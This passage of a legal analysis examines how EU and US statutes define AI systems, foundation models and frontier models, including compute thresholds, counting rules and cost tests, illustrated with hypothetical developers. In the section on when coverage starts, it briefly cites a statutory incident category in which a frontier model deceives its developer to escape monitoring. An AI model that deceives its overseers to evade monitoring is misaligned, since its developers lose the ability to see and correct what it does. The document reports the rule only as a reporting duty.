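A third Bulgarian reference comes closer to the definition. In a dispute between two insurers, an expert prepared his report with software that simulates a road accident from data he enters, according to MLex's *Bulgarian questions on ‘high-risk AI’ reach top EU court* (2026). The Sofia court asks whether a program that "generates automated outcomes or uses elements of artificial intelligence" can be a high-risk AI system. Because of the "or", the first half alone would cover the clerk's spreadsheet. If the expert's software only applies equations of motion that people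 wrote, it probably doesn't infer anything in the sense of recital 12.

The Court could decide the case without ruling on whether the software is an AI system. EU Law Radar's *Case C-245/25, DZI*, which listed the case as pending in August 2026, points out that the relevant high-risk category covers systems used by judicial authorities or on their behalf, and that an expert is not a judicial authority. The dispute also began before the relevant rules applied. EU Law Radar suggests that the Court might still consider how strongly the judge relies on the software's output, much as it considered reliance on credit scores in a 2023 ruling under data-protection law.

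### The American definitions

The first sentence of the older federal definition is broader because it does not include the word "infers". It requires only that a machine-based system make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, which the clerk's formula does. But under the second sentence of the definition in the U.S. Code, AI systems use machine and human-based inputs to (A) "perceive real and virtual environments", (B) turn those perceptions into models by automated analysis, "and" (C) use the models to formulate options.

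If the second sentence of the definition sets conditions, the clerk's formula is not AI, because it builds no model from anything it perceives. The surplusage canon favours that reading, since the sentence would otherwise have no effect. But the word "means" introduces only the first sentence, and the second reads like a description of how AI usually works. A court would probably still treat the second sentence as a limit, at least to avoid classifying every payroll program as artificial intelligence.

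A court could not apply item (A) too literally. It refers to "real and virtual" environments, while the first sentence of the definition refers to "real or virtual environments". A chatbot that receives only text perceives no real environment, so it would be excluded if "and" required both. Courts have read "and" as "or" to avoid such results, as they did with the law on ginning and compressing cotton. The list of outputs also does not mention content, which is another obstacle to covering the chatbot. But the European Commission observes that content is technically a sequence of predictions or decisions, and a chatbot that discusses loans will also make recommendations.

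A credit score based on logistic regression fits the definition more easily. The same section defines machine learning as "an application of artificial intelligence" that lets systems learn from data without explicit programming. If logistic regression is machine learning, as engineers usually say, the statute treats it as AI. This mattered little while the definition governed only research programmes, but President Biden's Executive Order 14110 adopted it in 2023.

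Section 238(g) is the most open-ended of the five wordings. It uses "includes" before a list of alternatives, so a system that fits any one item is covered, and a system that fits none may still be covered. The chatbot is covered because one item names neural networks. The credit score fits the item on systems that learn from data. Even the clerk's formula is arguably covered, since another item covers software that solves tasks "requiring human-like" cognition, and a person needs some thought to judge a loan application.

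The White House budget office, which uses section 238(g) in its rules for federal agencies, closed part of this gap in a 2024 memorandum. It excluded systems whose behaviour depends only on human-defined rules, and stated that a system's type or small number of parameters does not make it too simple to qualify. The European guidelines, by contrast, exclude some systems because they are simple.

| Definition | Clerk's formula | Regression score | Chatbot |
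|---|---|---|---|
| OECD (2023) | Probably not | Probably | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Article 3(1) | No | Probably, despite the guidelines | Yes |
| 15 U.S.C. 9401(3) | Only if the second sentence sets no conditions | Probably | Probably |
| Section 238(g) | Arguable | Probably | Yes |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Probably not | Probably | Yes |

### The three-part test for a foundation model

A credit-scoring model may be an "artificial intelligence model" in California and New York, but the frontier-model acts do not cover it because it is not a foundation model. Both states require a foundation model to meet "all of the following" conditions. Its developer must have trained it on "a broad data set" and designed it for "generality of output", and it must be adaptable to "a wide range of distinctive tasks". Because the list is affirmative, *Pulsifer* raises no doubt that a model failing any one condition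 falls outside the definition.

Drafters chose this test to keep narrow software out, but it could also exclude a dangerous model. A developer might train a model only on DNA and protein sequences, using 3 × 10^26 operations. The model could design proteins and predict how a mutation would change a virus, but it could not hold a conversation or write a program. It would meet the computing threshold, so whether the definition covers it would depend on the test's three parts.

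The state's best argument is that the model is adaptable, since designing an enzyme, finding a disease gene and predicting a virus's spread between species are different tasks. It is less clear that the data is broad. A biologist would consider sequences from every known branch of life broad, but they are all one kind of data. The state would have the most trouble showing "generality of output", because the model produces only sequences and scores. Neither act defines "broad" or "generality". A judge who consulted machine-learning usage would find that engineers call such systems "biological foundation models", which helps the state, though the term may only mean that biologists adapt the model to many tasks within biology.

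The purpose of the acts supports the same reading. Expert-level help with a biological weapon is the first kind of conduct in the definition of "catastrophic risk", and a court might hesitate to conclude that legislators left out a model so well suited to giving it. The developer would respond by citing Executive Order 14110. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that the order's general definition required training on "broad data", but its lower threshold for models trained primarily on biological sequences did not. California's legislators adopted the order's main threshold but not the lower one. A federal judge would find this argument persuasive, and a California judge probably would too, because "generality" would mean little if it covered specialist models.

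For now the problem is hypothetical. ESM3, a protein model that EvolutionaryScale released in 2024, took about 10^24 operations to train, which is ten times the executive order's biological threshold and roughly a hundredth of California's threshold. A biology model of that size falls outside the state acts whether or not it is a foundation model. To cover such models, a legislature would have to change both parts of the definition, because if it only lowered the compute threshold, developers could still argue that their models are not general enough to be foundation models.

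A general model that a developer later specialises is a different case. Suppose a company trains a chatbot on text from across the internet and then fine-tunes it on virology. The company could argue that it designed the final version for a single field. The state could reply that the training data remain broad and that the model still has its general abilities. It could add that both acts count the computing used for later modifications to "a preceding foundation model", which would be odd if modifying a model usually took it out of the act. The company would need to show that it had removed the general abilities.

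The EU has a similar gap. Its definition of a general-purpose model requires "significant generality" and the ability to perform many distinct tasks. The Commission explained in July 2025 guidelines that a model trained only to transcribe speech or play chess is not general-purpose, even if its training used more than the Commission's indicative figure of 10^23 operations.

### New York City's hiring law

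Laws about automated decisions define the systems they cover partly by how people use the output. New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, requires employers that use an "automated employment decision tool" to have an independent auditor test it for bias each year, to publish a summary of the results and to notify candidates. The law defines such a tool as a computational process that is derived from machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics or AI and issues a simplified output, such as a score. The definition covers a process only if the employer uses its output "to substantially assist or replace discretionary decision making".

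In ordinary speech, a score that a recruiter consults for every applicant substantially assists her. But the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection issued a rule that confined the phrase to three situations:

- The employer relies solely on the output and considers nothing else.
- The output is one of several criteria, and the employer gives it more weight than any other.
- The employer uses the output to overrule conclusions drawn from other factors, including human judgment.

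If an employer gives a software score 40% of the weight, an interview 40% and references 20%, it needs no audit, because the score does not outweigh the interview. An employer that gives the score 20% and ten other criteria 8% each does need an audit, although its score counts for half as much. An employer can therefore fall outside the law by adding one criterion with the same weight as the score, or by telling its recruiters that the score is only advice.

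The department also narrowed the technical half of the definition. Under its rule, a computer must "at least in part" identify the inputs, the relative importance placed on them and, where applicable, the model's other parameters, in order to improve the accuracy of a prediction or classification. This excludes a formula that a clerk writes by hand to rank candidates, but covers a logistic regression if software helped to choose both the inputs and the weights. If people picked every input and the computer found only the weights, the employer could argue that the score falls outside the law because the rule joins inputs and weights with "and". The city could answer that the rule requires the computer to do only part of the identifying, and that finding the weights is enough.

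For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers to measure compliance. They found 18 published audits and 13 notices to candidates. The title refers to the ambiguity of a missing audit. People outside the company can't tell whether the employer broke the law, uses no such tool, or decided that its recruiters keep enough discretion for the law not to apply.

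The New York State Comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The department had looked at 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had received only two complaints about such tools in two years. Weak enforcement therefore seems to explain part of the low count, along with the definition. The two problems are connected because an inspector who finds no audit on an employer's website still has to find out how much weight the employer gives the score.

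### Colorado's wording

Colorado first used a broader test. Its 2024 AI act covered systems that made, or were a "substantial factor" in making, a "consequential decision", such as one about a job, a loan or housing. A substantial factor had to assist in the decision, be capable of altering its outcome, and come from an AI system. All three conditions were required, but each was easy to meet. The 40% score would have qualified, since a different score could have changed who got the job.

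In 2026 the legislature replaced that act with a statute on automated decision-making technology, which covers technology whose output materially influences a consequential decision. The new term matters because a dispute under the old act could begin with whether the software was AI at all, while the new statute focuses on the effect of the software's output. Lawyers can still dispute what "materially" means, but a score with 40% of the weight would very likely qualify, and an equally weighted interview would not exempt the tool.

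California's privacy regulations on automated decisions are closer to New York City's rule. They apply when technology replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, meaning that the business decides without human involvement. Human involvement counts only if the person knows how to interpret the output, reviews it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. A recruiter who approves every ranking without reading the applications fails the second condition, so the regulations apply to her employer.

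| Test | Score with 40% of the weight, equal to an interview |
|---|---|
| New York City, words of the statute alone | Probably covered |
| New York City, under the department's rule | Not covered |
| Colorado, 2024 act | Covered |
| Colorado, replacement statute | Very likely covered |
| California privacy regulations | Not covered if a person properly reviews the decision |

Maldonado argues that laws on discrimination and similar harms should apply to how people use a system, and that frontier laws should stay focused on the models. That division fits the kinds of harm, but it makes the facts harder to check. Outside researchers can estimate the computing used to train a large model from its hardware and training time, but they cannot estimate how much attention a recruiter gave to a score, and the only records of that are usually the employer's.

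## What does "10^26 operations" measure, and which computing counts?

In California and New York, a foundation model is a frontier model if its developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations. This is the total number of arithmetic steps, not the number per second. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares it to the distance a car has travelled. An Nvidia A100 chip can perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one chip running for a week performs 1.9 × 10^20 operations. At that rate, the chip would need about 10,000 years to reach 10^26.

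Developers have to estimate the total. Heim and Koessler noted that no standard method existed, and the state acts do not supply one.

### Two ways to reach a total

Suppose a company called Larch trains a language model with 400 billion active parameters on 30 trillion tokens. Parameters are the numbers that training adjusts, and tokens are words or pieces of words. To process one token, the model multiplies each parameter by an input and adds the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Working out how to adjust that parameter takes about four more. Training therefore costs about six operations per parameter per token:

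6 × (4 × 10^11) × (3 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) give this formula for some large language models that use all their parameters for every token. For models that use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, the estimator counts only the active ones.

The second method multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, the time in seconds and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed the chips reached. Larch used 15,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations a second, for 100 days. At peak speed they would have performed 1.3 × 10^26 operations, which is over the threshold. But chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or one another. If Larch's chips averaged 55% of peak, the total is 7.1 × 10^25, almost the same as the first estimate.

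An outsider might learn from a leaked contract how many chips Larch rented and for how long, but is unlikely to learn the utilisation. Larch's own staff could get it wrong, because common monitoring software reports how much of the time a chip was busy, and that figure can be near 100% while the chip does half the arithmetic it can do.

Larch then uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. That brings the total to 8.7 × 10^25, still under the threshold. But before the main run, Larch had also used 2 × 10^25 operations to have an older model write some of the training text, known as synthetic data. If that computing counts, the total is 1.07 × 10^26 and Larch has a frontier model. The California and New York definitions mention reinforcement learning but not synthetic data.

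Heim and Koessler thought the exact counting method was not critical, because the computing used for the largest runs was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, a 50% difference in the count changes the date the industry passes a threshold by only three or four months. That is a fair answer for a policymaker watching the trend, but it does not help a company just below the threshold, and a company that wants to avoid the duties may aim to be there.

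### What is one operation?

The state acts refer to "10^26 integer or floating-point operations". Integer operations are arithmetic on whole numbers. Almost all training uses floating-point arithmetic, but developers sometimes convert a finished model to 8-bit integers so that generating text costs less. They could do the same when a model writes synthetic data or attempts tasks in reinforcement learning.

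The words "integer" and "floating-point" describe what goes into a single total. Similarly, a bus sign that permits "60 seated or standing passengers" does not allow 60 of each. If a model took 7 × 10^25 floating-point operations and 4 × 10^25 integer operations, its developer would therefore have a weak argument that the model falls below the threshold because neither kind exceeds 10^26. Adding the two kinds together also prevents a developer from escaping the law by moving part of the work to integers. A court would probably still leave out some integer operations performed during training, such as those that locate data in memory, because specialists exclude them from their estimates.

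The EU AI Act sets its threshold in floating-point operations only. A developer that trained a model mostly with integer operations could argue that it had not reached the threshold. The Commission could still place the model in the systemic-risk category by a separate decision.

The European Commission counts all operations equally, whatever their precision, and rejects the argument that an 8-bit operation should count as half a 16-bit one because it involves less work. The state acts give no weights either, so the natural reading is the same. Under the hardware method, an estimator who uses a chip's 16-bit speed for an 8-bit run could report about half the true number, because the chip can perform roughly twice as many 8-bit operations a second.

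A less obvious dispute is whether the multiplication and addition that each parameter requires count as one operation or two. Most AI chips perform both in one instruction, and IEEE 754, the main technical standard for floating-point arithmetic, defines this "fused multiply-add" as a single operation. Counting it that way would reduce Larch's total from 1.07 × 10^26 to about 5.4 × 10^25. Larch would still probably lose, because chip makers count two operations when they advertise speeds, and the factor of six in the Commission's formula is also based on two. An expert could easily show that counting two is the settled usage in the field.

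The federal export rules for AI chips, which the Commerce Department revised in 2023, settle both points by doubling a chip's multiply-and-add speed and then multiplying the result by the number of bits in each operation. A state could cite these rules to show that lawmakers who want to weight operations by precision do so expressly.

### Which activities count

Both state acts require the total to include the original training run and later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other "material modifications" of an earlier foundation model. Courts would probably treat that list as non-exhaustive, so other computing may also count, but only if the model "was trained using" it.

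Specialists have usually counted less than this. According to *The Role of Compute Thresholds*, estimates typically cover only the final pre-training run, the long first stage in which a model learns from a large and varied body of data. Heim and Koessler recommended that regulators do the same. They argued that the known relationship between computing and performance is based on pre-training alone, and that developers fine-tune a model so many times that measuring again each time would be impractical. They also noted that fine-tuning used little computing, usually about 1% as much as pre-training and at most about 14% in the large models they knew of.

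Their last point is out of date. When xAI presented Grok 4 in July 2025, it showed reinforcement learning using about as much computing as pre-training. A count limited to pre-training would miss about half of the computing used to train such a model. That count would still be easier to make before training starts than a full one. According to the text in AGORA, when California's Department of Technology recommends changes to the definitions, it must consider how easily the test can be applied before training, how simple it is, and whether outsiders can verify it.

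| Computing | European Commission's guidelines | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts |
| Experiments and abandoned runs | Does not count | Probably does not count |
| Evaluations and safety testing | Does not count | Probably does not count |
| Private synthetic data | Counts, including discarded text | Disputed |
| Training the larger model used for distillation | Does not count | Probably does not count |
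| Earlier training of weights that the developer reuses | Counts | Counts towards the model |

#### Failed runs and repeated work

Suppose Larch's first attempt at its model became unstable after 3 × 10^25 operations, and its engineers started again from nothing. Counting that attempt brings the total for pre-training and reinforcement learning to 1.17 × 10^26. But in ordinary usage, the amount of something used to make a product does not include what was used in an earlier failed attempt. The state acts also refer to "the original training run" in the singular. The Commission excludes computing that helps only through what people learn from it, such as exploratory research.

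The answer changes if the engineers resumed from a saved copy of the weights. The work done before the copy was saved counts, because the final model contains its results. The structural method leaves out the work lost between the copy and the failure, while the hardware method includes it unless somebody subtracts the time spent on it.

The two methods also differ when engineers save memory by discarding intermediate results and recalculating them later. Repeating all the forward calculations raises the count from six operations per parameter per token to eight, which would take Larch's pre-training from 7.2 × 10^25 to 9.6 × 10^25. With reinforcement learning, the total would be 1.11 × 10^26. The Commission excludes this recomputation. Under the state acts, an attorney general could argue that the chips did perform those operations to train the model, which is literally true. Larch's best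 reply is that engineers don't count them when they estimate training compute, and that two developers who trained identical models shouldn't have different duties because one had less memory.

#### Synthetic data

Recital 111 of the EU AI Act expressly counts the computing used for "synthetic data generation", along with pre-training and fine-tuning. The Commission applies this to data that is not publicly accessible, and includes the computing used to generate text that the developer discards. If a company generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it must count the computing for all 100, because it needed all of them to find the ten.

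This rule could determine whether Larch is above the American threshold. Suppose Larch kept only a tenth of the text that its older model wrote. Its total is 8.9 × 10^25, below the threshold, if only the computing for the kept text counts, but it is above the threshold if the computing for all the text counts.

The Commission makes an exception for public data because synthetic text on the internet may be impossible to tell apart from other text. That makes sense for text that a developer collects from elsewhere, but the wording also seems to cover text that the developer generated and published itself. A company could apparently lower its count by publishing its data.

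In the United States, the state could argue that the list is open and that Larch trained its model "using" the computing that produced the data. Synthetic data can also replace computing that would otherwise go into training on more text. Larch has three replies:

- In machine learning, training means adjusting a model's parameters, and writing text adjusts nothing.
- Everything named in the state definition changes the model itself.
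- California's legislators wrote their list a year after the EU adopted recital 111, and did not include synthetic data.

Larch's argument is somewhat better, mainly because the state's has no obvious limit. If the computing that makes data counts, so might the computing that transcribes videos or removes duplicate web pages. But Larch's reading is awkward too. The acts count "computing for" reinforcement learning, which presumably includes the large amounts of text a model generates as it attempts tasks. Generating the same text would then count if the model did it during reinforcement learning, but not if an older model had done it beforehand.

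#### Distillation

Suppose Larch's competitor uses 3 × 10^26 operations to train a large model, then only 2 × 10^25 to train a small one on the large model's outputs.

Under the state acts, the small model is probably not a frontier model. It has its own weights, so the competitor did not modify the large model to make it. New York's 2026 amendment, which removed the RAISE Act's coverage of distilled models, supports this reading. A court could decide otherwise if the competitor made the small model by deleting parts of the large one and training what remained. That looks much more like a "material modification" of a preceding model, and the 3 × 10^26 operations would then count.

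The European Commission's rule is nearly the same. It excludes the computing used to train the larger model but includes the computing used to train any existing weights that a developer merges or uses as a starting point. The computing used to generate private training text for the smaller model with the larger one would apparently count, because that text is synthetic data.

The European exclusion is less secure than it looks, for two reasons. Recital 111 covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model", and a company that trains a large model only to teach a small one arguably has that intention. The Commission also treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model, and notes that distillation makes a model's boundaries hard to define. On that view, a company's small model might share the status of its larger one, while an identical model distilled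 by a rival would not.

### Building on another developer's model

Suppose Larch had published the weights of a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company, Birch, fine-tuned it with 2 × 10^25 more, for a total of 1.1 × 10^26. The state definitions count "the original training run" without requiring that the developer did that run itself, so Birch's version is a frontier model. The Future of Privacy Forum also reads California's figure as the total for initial training and later modifications.

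That does not make Birch a frontier developer, because a frontier developer must also be a person who "has used, or intends to use" enough computing on the model to meet the threshold, and Birch itself used only 2 × 10^25 operations. Larch is not a frontier developer either, because its own model stayed below 10^26. On this reading, Birch's model is a frontier model under the acts, but nobody has a duty for it.

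The surplusage canon favours Birch. An attorney general might answer that Birch "used" Larch's computing by building on its result, and that the threshold provision adds the two together. But if building on the result were enough, anyone who had trained a frontier model would automatically meet the condition, and the words "the person has used" would add nothing. The practical result also favours Birch, because under the attorney general's reading a student who fine-tuned a published frontier model on a laptop would become a frontier developer.

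SB 1047 had a separate threshold for fine-tuning. According to *SB 1047*, a California State Assembly committee analysis of the bill, fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model. SB 53 has no such threshold.

The Commission considers a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model to be the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that trained the original. This is an "indicative criterion" for a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. For Birch, the threshold is 3 × 10^25 operations, a third of the original model's 9 × 10^25, so its 2 × 10^25 is not enough.

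But Birch may not know how much computing Larch used. If Birch can neither find out nor estimate it, the Commission instead uses a third of the relevant legal threshold. For a model with systemic risk, that is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24, and Birch's work is six times that. Birch would then be the provider of a model with systemic risk and would have to notify the Commission. Its legal position for the same modification therefore depends on whether Larch publishes a number. For an original model without systemic risk, the substitute is a third of 10^23.

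The Commission expects few modifications to meet the criterion at present. A company whose modification meets it needs to document only the modification and the data used for it. But if the original model has systemic risk, the company must also assess and reduce the risks of the modified model.

### When coverage starts

The dispute over the stolen weights arose from the mismatch between a model that "was trained" and a developer who has only "initiated the training". That mismatch also affects when a company's duties begin.

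Suppose Larch starts a new run on 1 March and plans to use 2 × 10^26 operations by 1 September. At a steady pace, it passes 10^26 on 1 June. Larch is a frontier developer from 1 March because it has started training and intends to use enough computing, but the model's status is less clear.

September is the least plausible date. By June Larch has trained the model with more than 10^26 operations, even though more training will follow. If training had to be finished, a company that updated its model continuously might never have a frontier model. The choice between March and June is closer. The words "was trained" favour June, but the definition of a frontier developer refers to starting to train "a frontier model", which suggests that a model can be one from the first day of training.

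The choice does not affect the transparency report, which is due when the developer releases the model, but it does affect whether the developer must report incidents during training. One kind of critical safety incident is a frontier model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. If Larch discovers such behaviour on 1 April, it must tell the state under only one of the readings.

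Under the New York State Legislature's bill text, a large frontier developer may not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. This supports the March date because it implies that a model can be a frontier model while a company is still developing it.

A company's budget and chip reservations will usually show how much computing it intended to use. If Larch plans to use 9.5 × 10^25 operations and later decides to add enough reinforcement learning to reach 1.05 × 10^26, it becomes a frontier developer when it makes that decision, because it then intends to exceed 10^26. California's act has no grace period, so if Larch's revenues are above $500 million, it needs a published framework at that moment, even though its total is still below the threshold. A prudent company would prepare one before deciding. If Larch instead plans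 to use 2 × 10^26 operations and abandons the run at 4 × 10^25, it probably stops being a frontier developer, because the definition uses the present tense, "intends".

The state acts also leave open what it means to initiate training. Engineers often run many small tests before the main run. The Commission treats a model's life as beginning at the start of "the large pre-training run", and an American court could sensibly use the same starting point.

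Under the EU AI Act, a provider's first duty may arise even earlier, because it must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the 10^25 threshold or learning that it will. Companies reserve chips long in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main run begins. If Larch settled its plan in January, it would have to notify the Commission weeks before the first training step. A provider that expects to stay below the threshold has to monitor the computing it uses throughout the model's life, because later fine-tuning may push the total over the threshold.

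### Margin of error and the status of the European figures

The Commission accepts any estimation method if, in the provider's best judgement, the result is accurate to within 30%. The provider must document its assumptions, and a notification must give the figure to two significant digits. A company that reports 8 × 10^24 operations could therefore have followed the guidelines and still used as many as 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the threshold.

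The state acts have no such margin. For Larch, a 30% margin either side of 1.07 × 10^26 runs from about 7.5 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. An attorney general would have to persuade a court that the true figure was above 10^26, and two honest experts might testify to figures on opposite sides of that threshold. California excuses some false statements made reasonably and in good faith, but not a failure to publish a framework. An honest underestimate might still reduce the fine. New York's act, for example, ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

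The figures in the guidelines date from July 2025 and appear not to have changed. In April 2026 the European Commission's *General FAQ* still gave 10^23 operations for general-purpose models, 10^25 for systemic risk and one third for modifications. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm update of 30 July 2026, also gave 10^23. It gives 2026 dates for the guidelines, but these seem to be mistakes rather than signs of a new version. A revision is possible. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by MLex, lists a review of the compute threshold among the Commission's plans for the year.

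The guidelines do not bind providers or the Court of Justice, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. It gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026), it can request documents, obtain access to models and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that counted its computing as the guidelines advise has a good defence if the Commission investigates. But if the Court of Justice later read recital 111 more broadly, the provider might have to include computing that the Commission had told it to leave out.

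## What does "cost" mean in a threshold?

Two legislatures have tried to keep smaller developers out of frontier-model laws by adding a dollar threshold to the threshold for computing operations. Under California's vetoed SB 1047 and New York's original RAISE Act, a newly trained model also had to exceed $100 million in computing costs. A company can honestly give several different figures for the cost of a training run, even though most people find dollars easier to understand than floating-point operations.

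### A merchant's goods and a phone company's wires

The Telecommunications Act of 1996 requires established local phone companies to lease parts of their networks to new competitors at rates based on "the cost" of providing them. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told state regulators to calculate that cost as if the company used the most efficient technology available, even if its real equipment was different. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *Verizon Communications Inc. v. FCC* (2002), the established companies argued that "cost" plainly means what a company spent in the past.

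Seven of the eight justices who took part rejected this argument. Justice Souter wrote that a merchant, asked about the cost of his goods, may reasonably quote the current wholesale price, even if he paid more or less for the items on his shelves. Technical usage did not help the companies either. Regulators who set utility prices had often refused to count imprudent spending, and economists use "opportunity cost" to mean the value of the best alternative use of a resource, which is always forward-looking. Without a clearer indication of its meaning, Souter wrote, the word "cost" is "a chameleon". The same sentence of the act barred regulators from using the kind of proceeding that had traditionally relied on past spending.

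The Court then deferred to the FCC's choice of method, but federal courts have not deferred to agency readings since *Loper Bright*. A federal judge today would have to find the best meaning of an undefined "cost" independently, and dictionaries would be little help.

Suppose Larch trains a new model with slightly more than 10^26 operations on its 15,000 chips, which average 5.5 × 10^14 operations a second each:

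10^26 ÷ (5.5 × 10^14) = 1.8 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 50.5 million chip-hours

The run takes 140 days. Its cost depends on what the word includes.

| Meaning of "cost" | Assumed facts | Larch's figure |
|---|---|---|
| Price paid | Larch rents the chips on a long contract at $1.60 an hour | $81 million |
| Market price | Other customers pay $2.50 an hour on average | $126 million |
| Owned hardware | Larch bought the chips for $600 million and writes them off over four years | $58 million |
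| Owned hardware, faster write-off | The same, over two years | $115 million |
| Full cost | Market price, plus $70 million for staff and $50 million for failed runs | $246 million |

If a statute covered any model that "cost more than $100 million", Larch's accountants could move the model across the threshold by changing how quickly they write off the chips. California and New York avoided most of this problem by using market prices. Two developers that use the same computing get about the same figure, whether they rent their chips, own them or negotiate a discount.

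### What "the cost of which" refers to

Under the final text of California's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), a covered model had to use more than 10^26 operations, "the cost of which exceeds one hundred million dollars" when the developer calculated it using "the average market prices of cloud compute" at the start of training.

"Which" could refer to the model, the computing the developer used, or the 10^26 operations. The first reading would include salaries and data, but nobody can calculate salaries from the price of cloud computing. The committee's June 2024 analysis described a penalty of up to 10% of the cost, "excluding labor", of developing a model. The drafters evidently thought that the cost of development would include labor unless they excluded it.

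The choice between the other two readings could determine whether the bill covers a model. At $1.90 an hour, 10^26 operations cost $96 million. If Larch had used 1.3 × 10^26, its computing would have cost $125 million. Under the last-antecedent rule, "which" refers to the nearest words, the 10^26 operations, so the bill would not cover Larch's model or any other model trained when prices were that low. That meaning is unlikely. *SB 1047 Is Weakened* reproduces an earlier wording, "the cost of that quantity of computing power", and the California State Assembly committee described the test in nearly the same words. A court would therefore almost certainly count the cost of all the computing that Larch used.

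The phrase causes more trouble in the bill's definition of a "covered model derivative". Developers had to take care that derivatives, as well as the original models, did not pose unreasonable risks. One kind of derivative was a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million. If "which" means the computing actually used, a copy fine-tuned for $1 million was not a derivative, and the bill did not cover the cheapest modifications. If it means the 3 × 10^25 operations, every small modification counted, because that much computing costs $38 million at $2.50 an hour. The second result is the sensible one, and the version that the committee analysed in June had no cost condition here. But it depends on the reading that fails in the main definition, and courts presume that a phrase keeps one meaning throughout an act. The drafters seem to have copied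 the cost condition into a provision where it did not work.

### Whose market prices?

Cloud providers charge different prices in different countries, and customers who commit to a year pay less per hour than those who rent by the day. SB 1047 did not specify a country, a type of contract or a source for the average price. It used "prices" in the definition that was to apply until 2027 and "price" in the otherwise similar one that was to replace it. A change of wording usually signals a change of meaning, but a court would probably treat this one as a drafting mistake.

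The choice of chip can matter more than any of this. An older chip might average 1.5 × 10^14 operations a second and rent for $1.20 an hour. Performing 10^26 operations would then take 185 million chip-hours and cost $222 million. Larch's newer chips rent for $2.50 an hour but perform the same number of operations for $126 million. If a developer uses the older chips, should it calculate the cost from the chips it used, or from the cheapest way to buy the same number of operations?

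*Verizon* raised much the same question, since the FCC priced efficient equipment and the phone companies wanted to price their own. SB 1047's wording somewhat supports the FCC's approach, because it priced a quantity of operations and did not mention the developer's hardware. But an assessor would naturally start with the chip-hours in the developer's records, which are simpler to price. Larch could have defended either method.

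The words "at the start of training" do settle which date's prices apply. If the hourly price falls from $2.50 to $1.90 during the run, Larch must still use $2.50, and its model remains covered no matter how far prices fall later. A company whose planned model was slightly over the threshold could have avoided the bill by delaying training until prices fell.

### "As reasonably assessed by the developer"

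In the test for newly trained models, these words come last, after "the start of training" and without a comma. A narrow reading lets the developer assess only when training started, or perhaps only the market prices. In the test for fine-tuned models, they come right after "the cost of which" and between commas, so the developer plainly assesses the whole cost. Nobody has suggested a reason to trust a company that fine-tunes a model more than one that trains a model from scratch, so a court would probably give the phrase the wider meaning in both places. Neither reading gives the developer any latitude about whether it used more than 10^26 operations.

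"Reasonably" makes the test objective, so a developer that honestly guessed $95 million without looking up any prices would fail it. But a court applying these words should not replace the developer's defensible figure with its own.

Suppose three surveys put the average hourly price at $1.90, $2.10 and $2.50 when Larch began training. At those prices, the training run cost $96 million, $106 million or $126 million. Larch uses the first survey and concludes that its model is not covered. The attorney general would have to show that no sensible developer would have relied on that survey, perhaps because it covered only a few small providers. Evidence that Larch had used the $2.50 figure when it told investors what the model was worth would be very damaging to its case. A judge would look harder at a figure slightly below the threshold than at one far from it. The judge would also give more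 weight to a calculation made before the run than to one that Larch's lawyers prepared afterwards.

SB 1047's wording would have protected developers more than SB 53's good-faith exception for certain false statements does. Under SB 1047, a reasonable underestimate of cost would have taken the model out of the definition, so none of the duties that depended on the model being covered would have applied.

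### From a wider test to a narrower one

In the May 2024 version, a model could meet either the operations count or a test of ability. The final version replaced the ability test with a cost test, which a model must meet in addition to the operations count. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* explains that a condition joined by "or" can only add models to a definition, while one joined by "and" can only remove them. The May version could therefore cover small models that became dangerous, and the final version can exclude large models that become cheap and ordinary.

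Senator Wiener, the bill's author, described the change as a concession to smaller companies. Transformer's *Wiener* quotes him as saying "We're not looking to cover startups". At first the change would have excluded almost nobody, because 10^26 operations cost more than $100 million at 2024 prices. But on Larch's chips, 10^26 operations cost $100 million at an hourly price of $1.98. Below that price, a model can pass 10^26 operations and still cost too little to be covered.

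If the price of an operation halved every two years, Larch's $126 million run would cost $63 million after two years and $32 million after four. Reaching $100 million would take about 1.6 × 10^26 operations at the first price and 3.2 × 10^26 at the second. Coverage would then depend only on the dollar figure, because any model that cost more than $100 million would also have used more than 10^26 operations.

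The bill also raised the dollar amount each year with consumer prices, starting in 2026. At 3% inflation, $100 million becomes about $109 million after three years. Such adjustments usually keep a threshold's real value constant, but here the goods were getting cheaper, so the adjustment would have excluded more models each year.

Starting in 2027, a state agency could have changed the operations threshold but not the cost threshold. The committee acknowledged that the Legislature might have to act again if the cost of 10^26 operations fell below $100 million and such models proved dangerous. The agency could not have covered those models by lowering the operations threshold, because they would still have cost too little to meet the cost threshold.

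### The original RAISE Act

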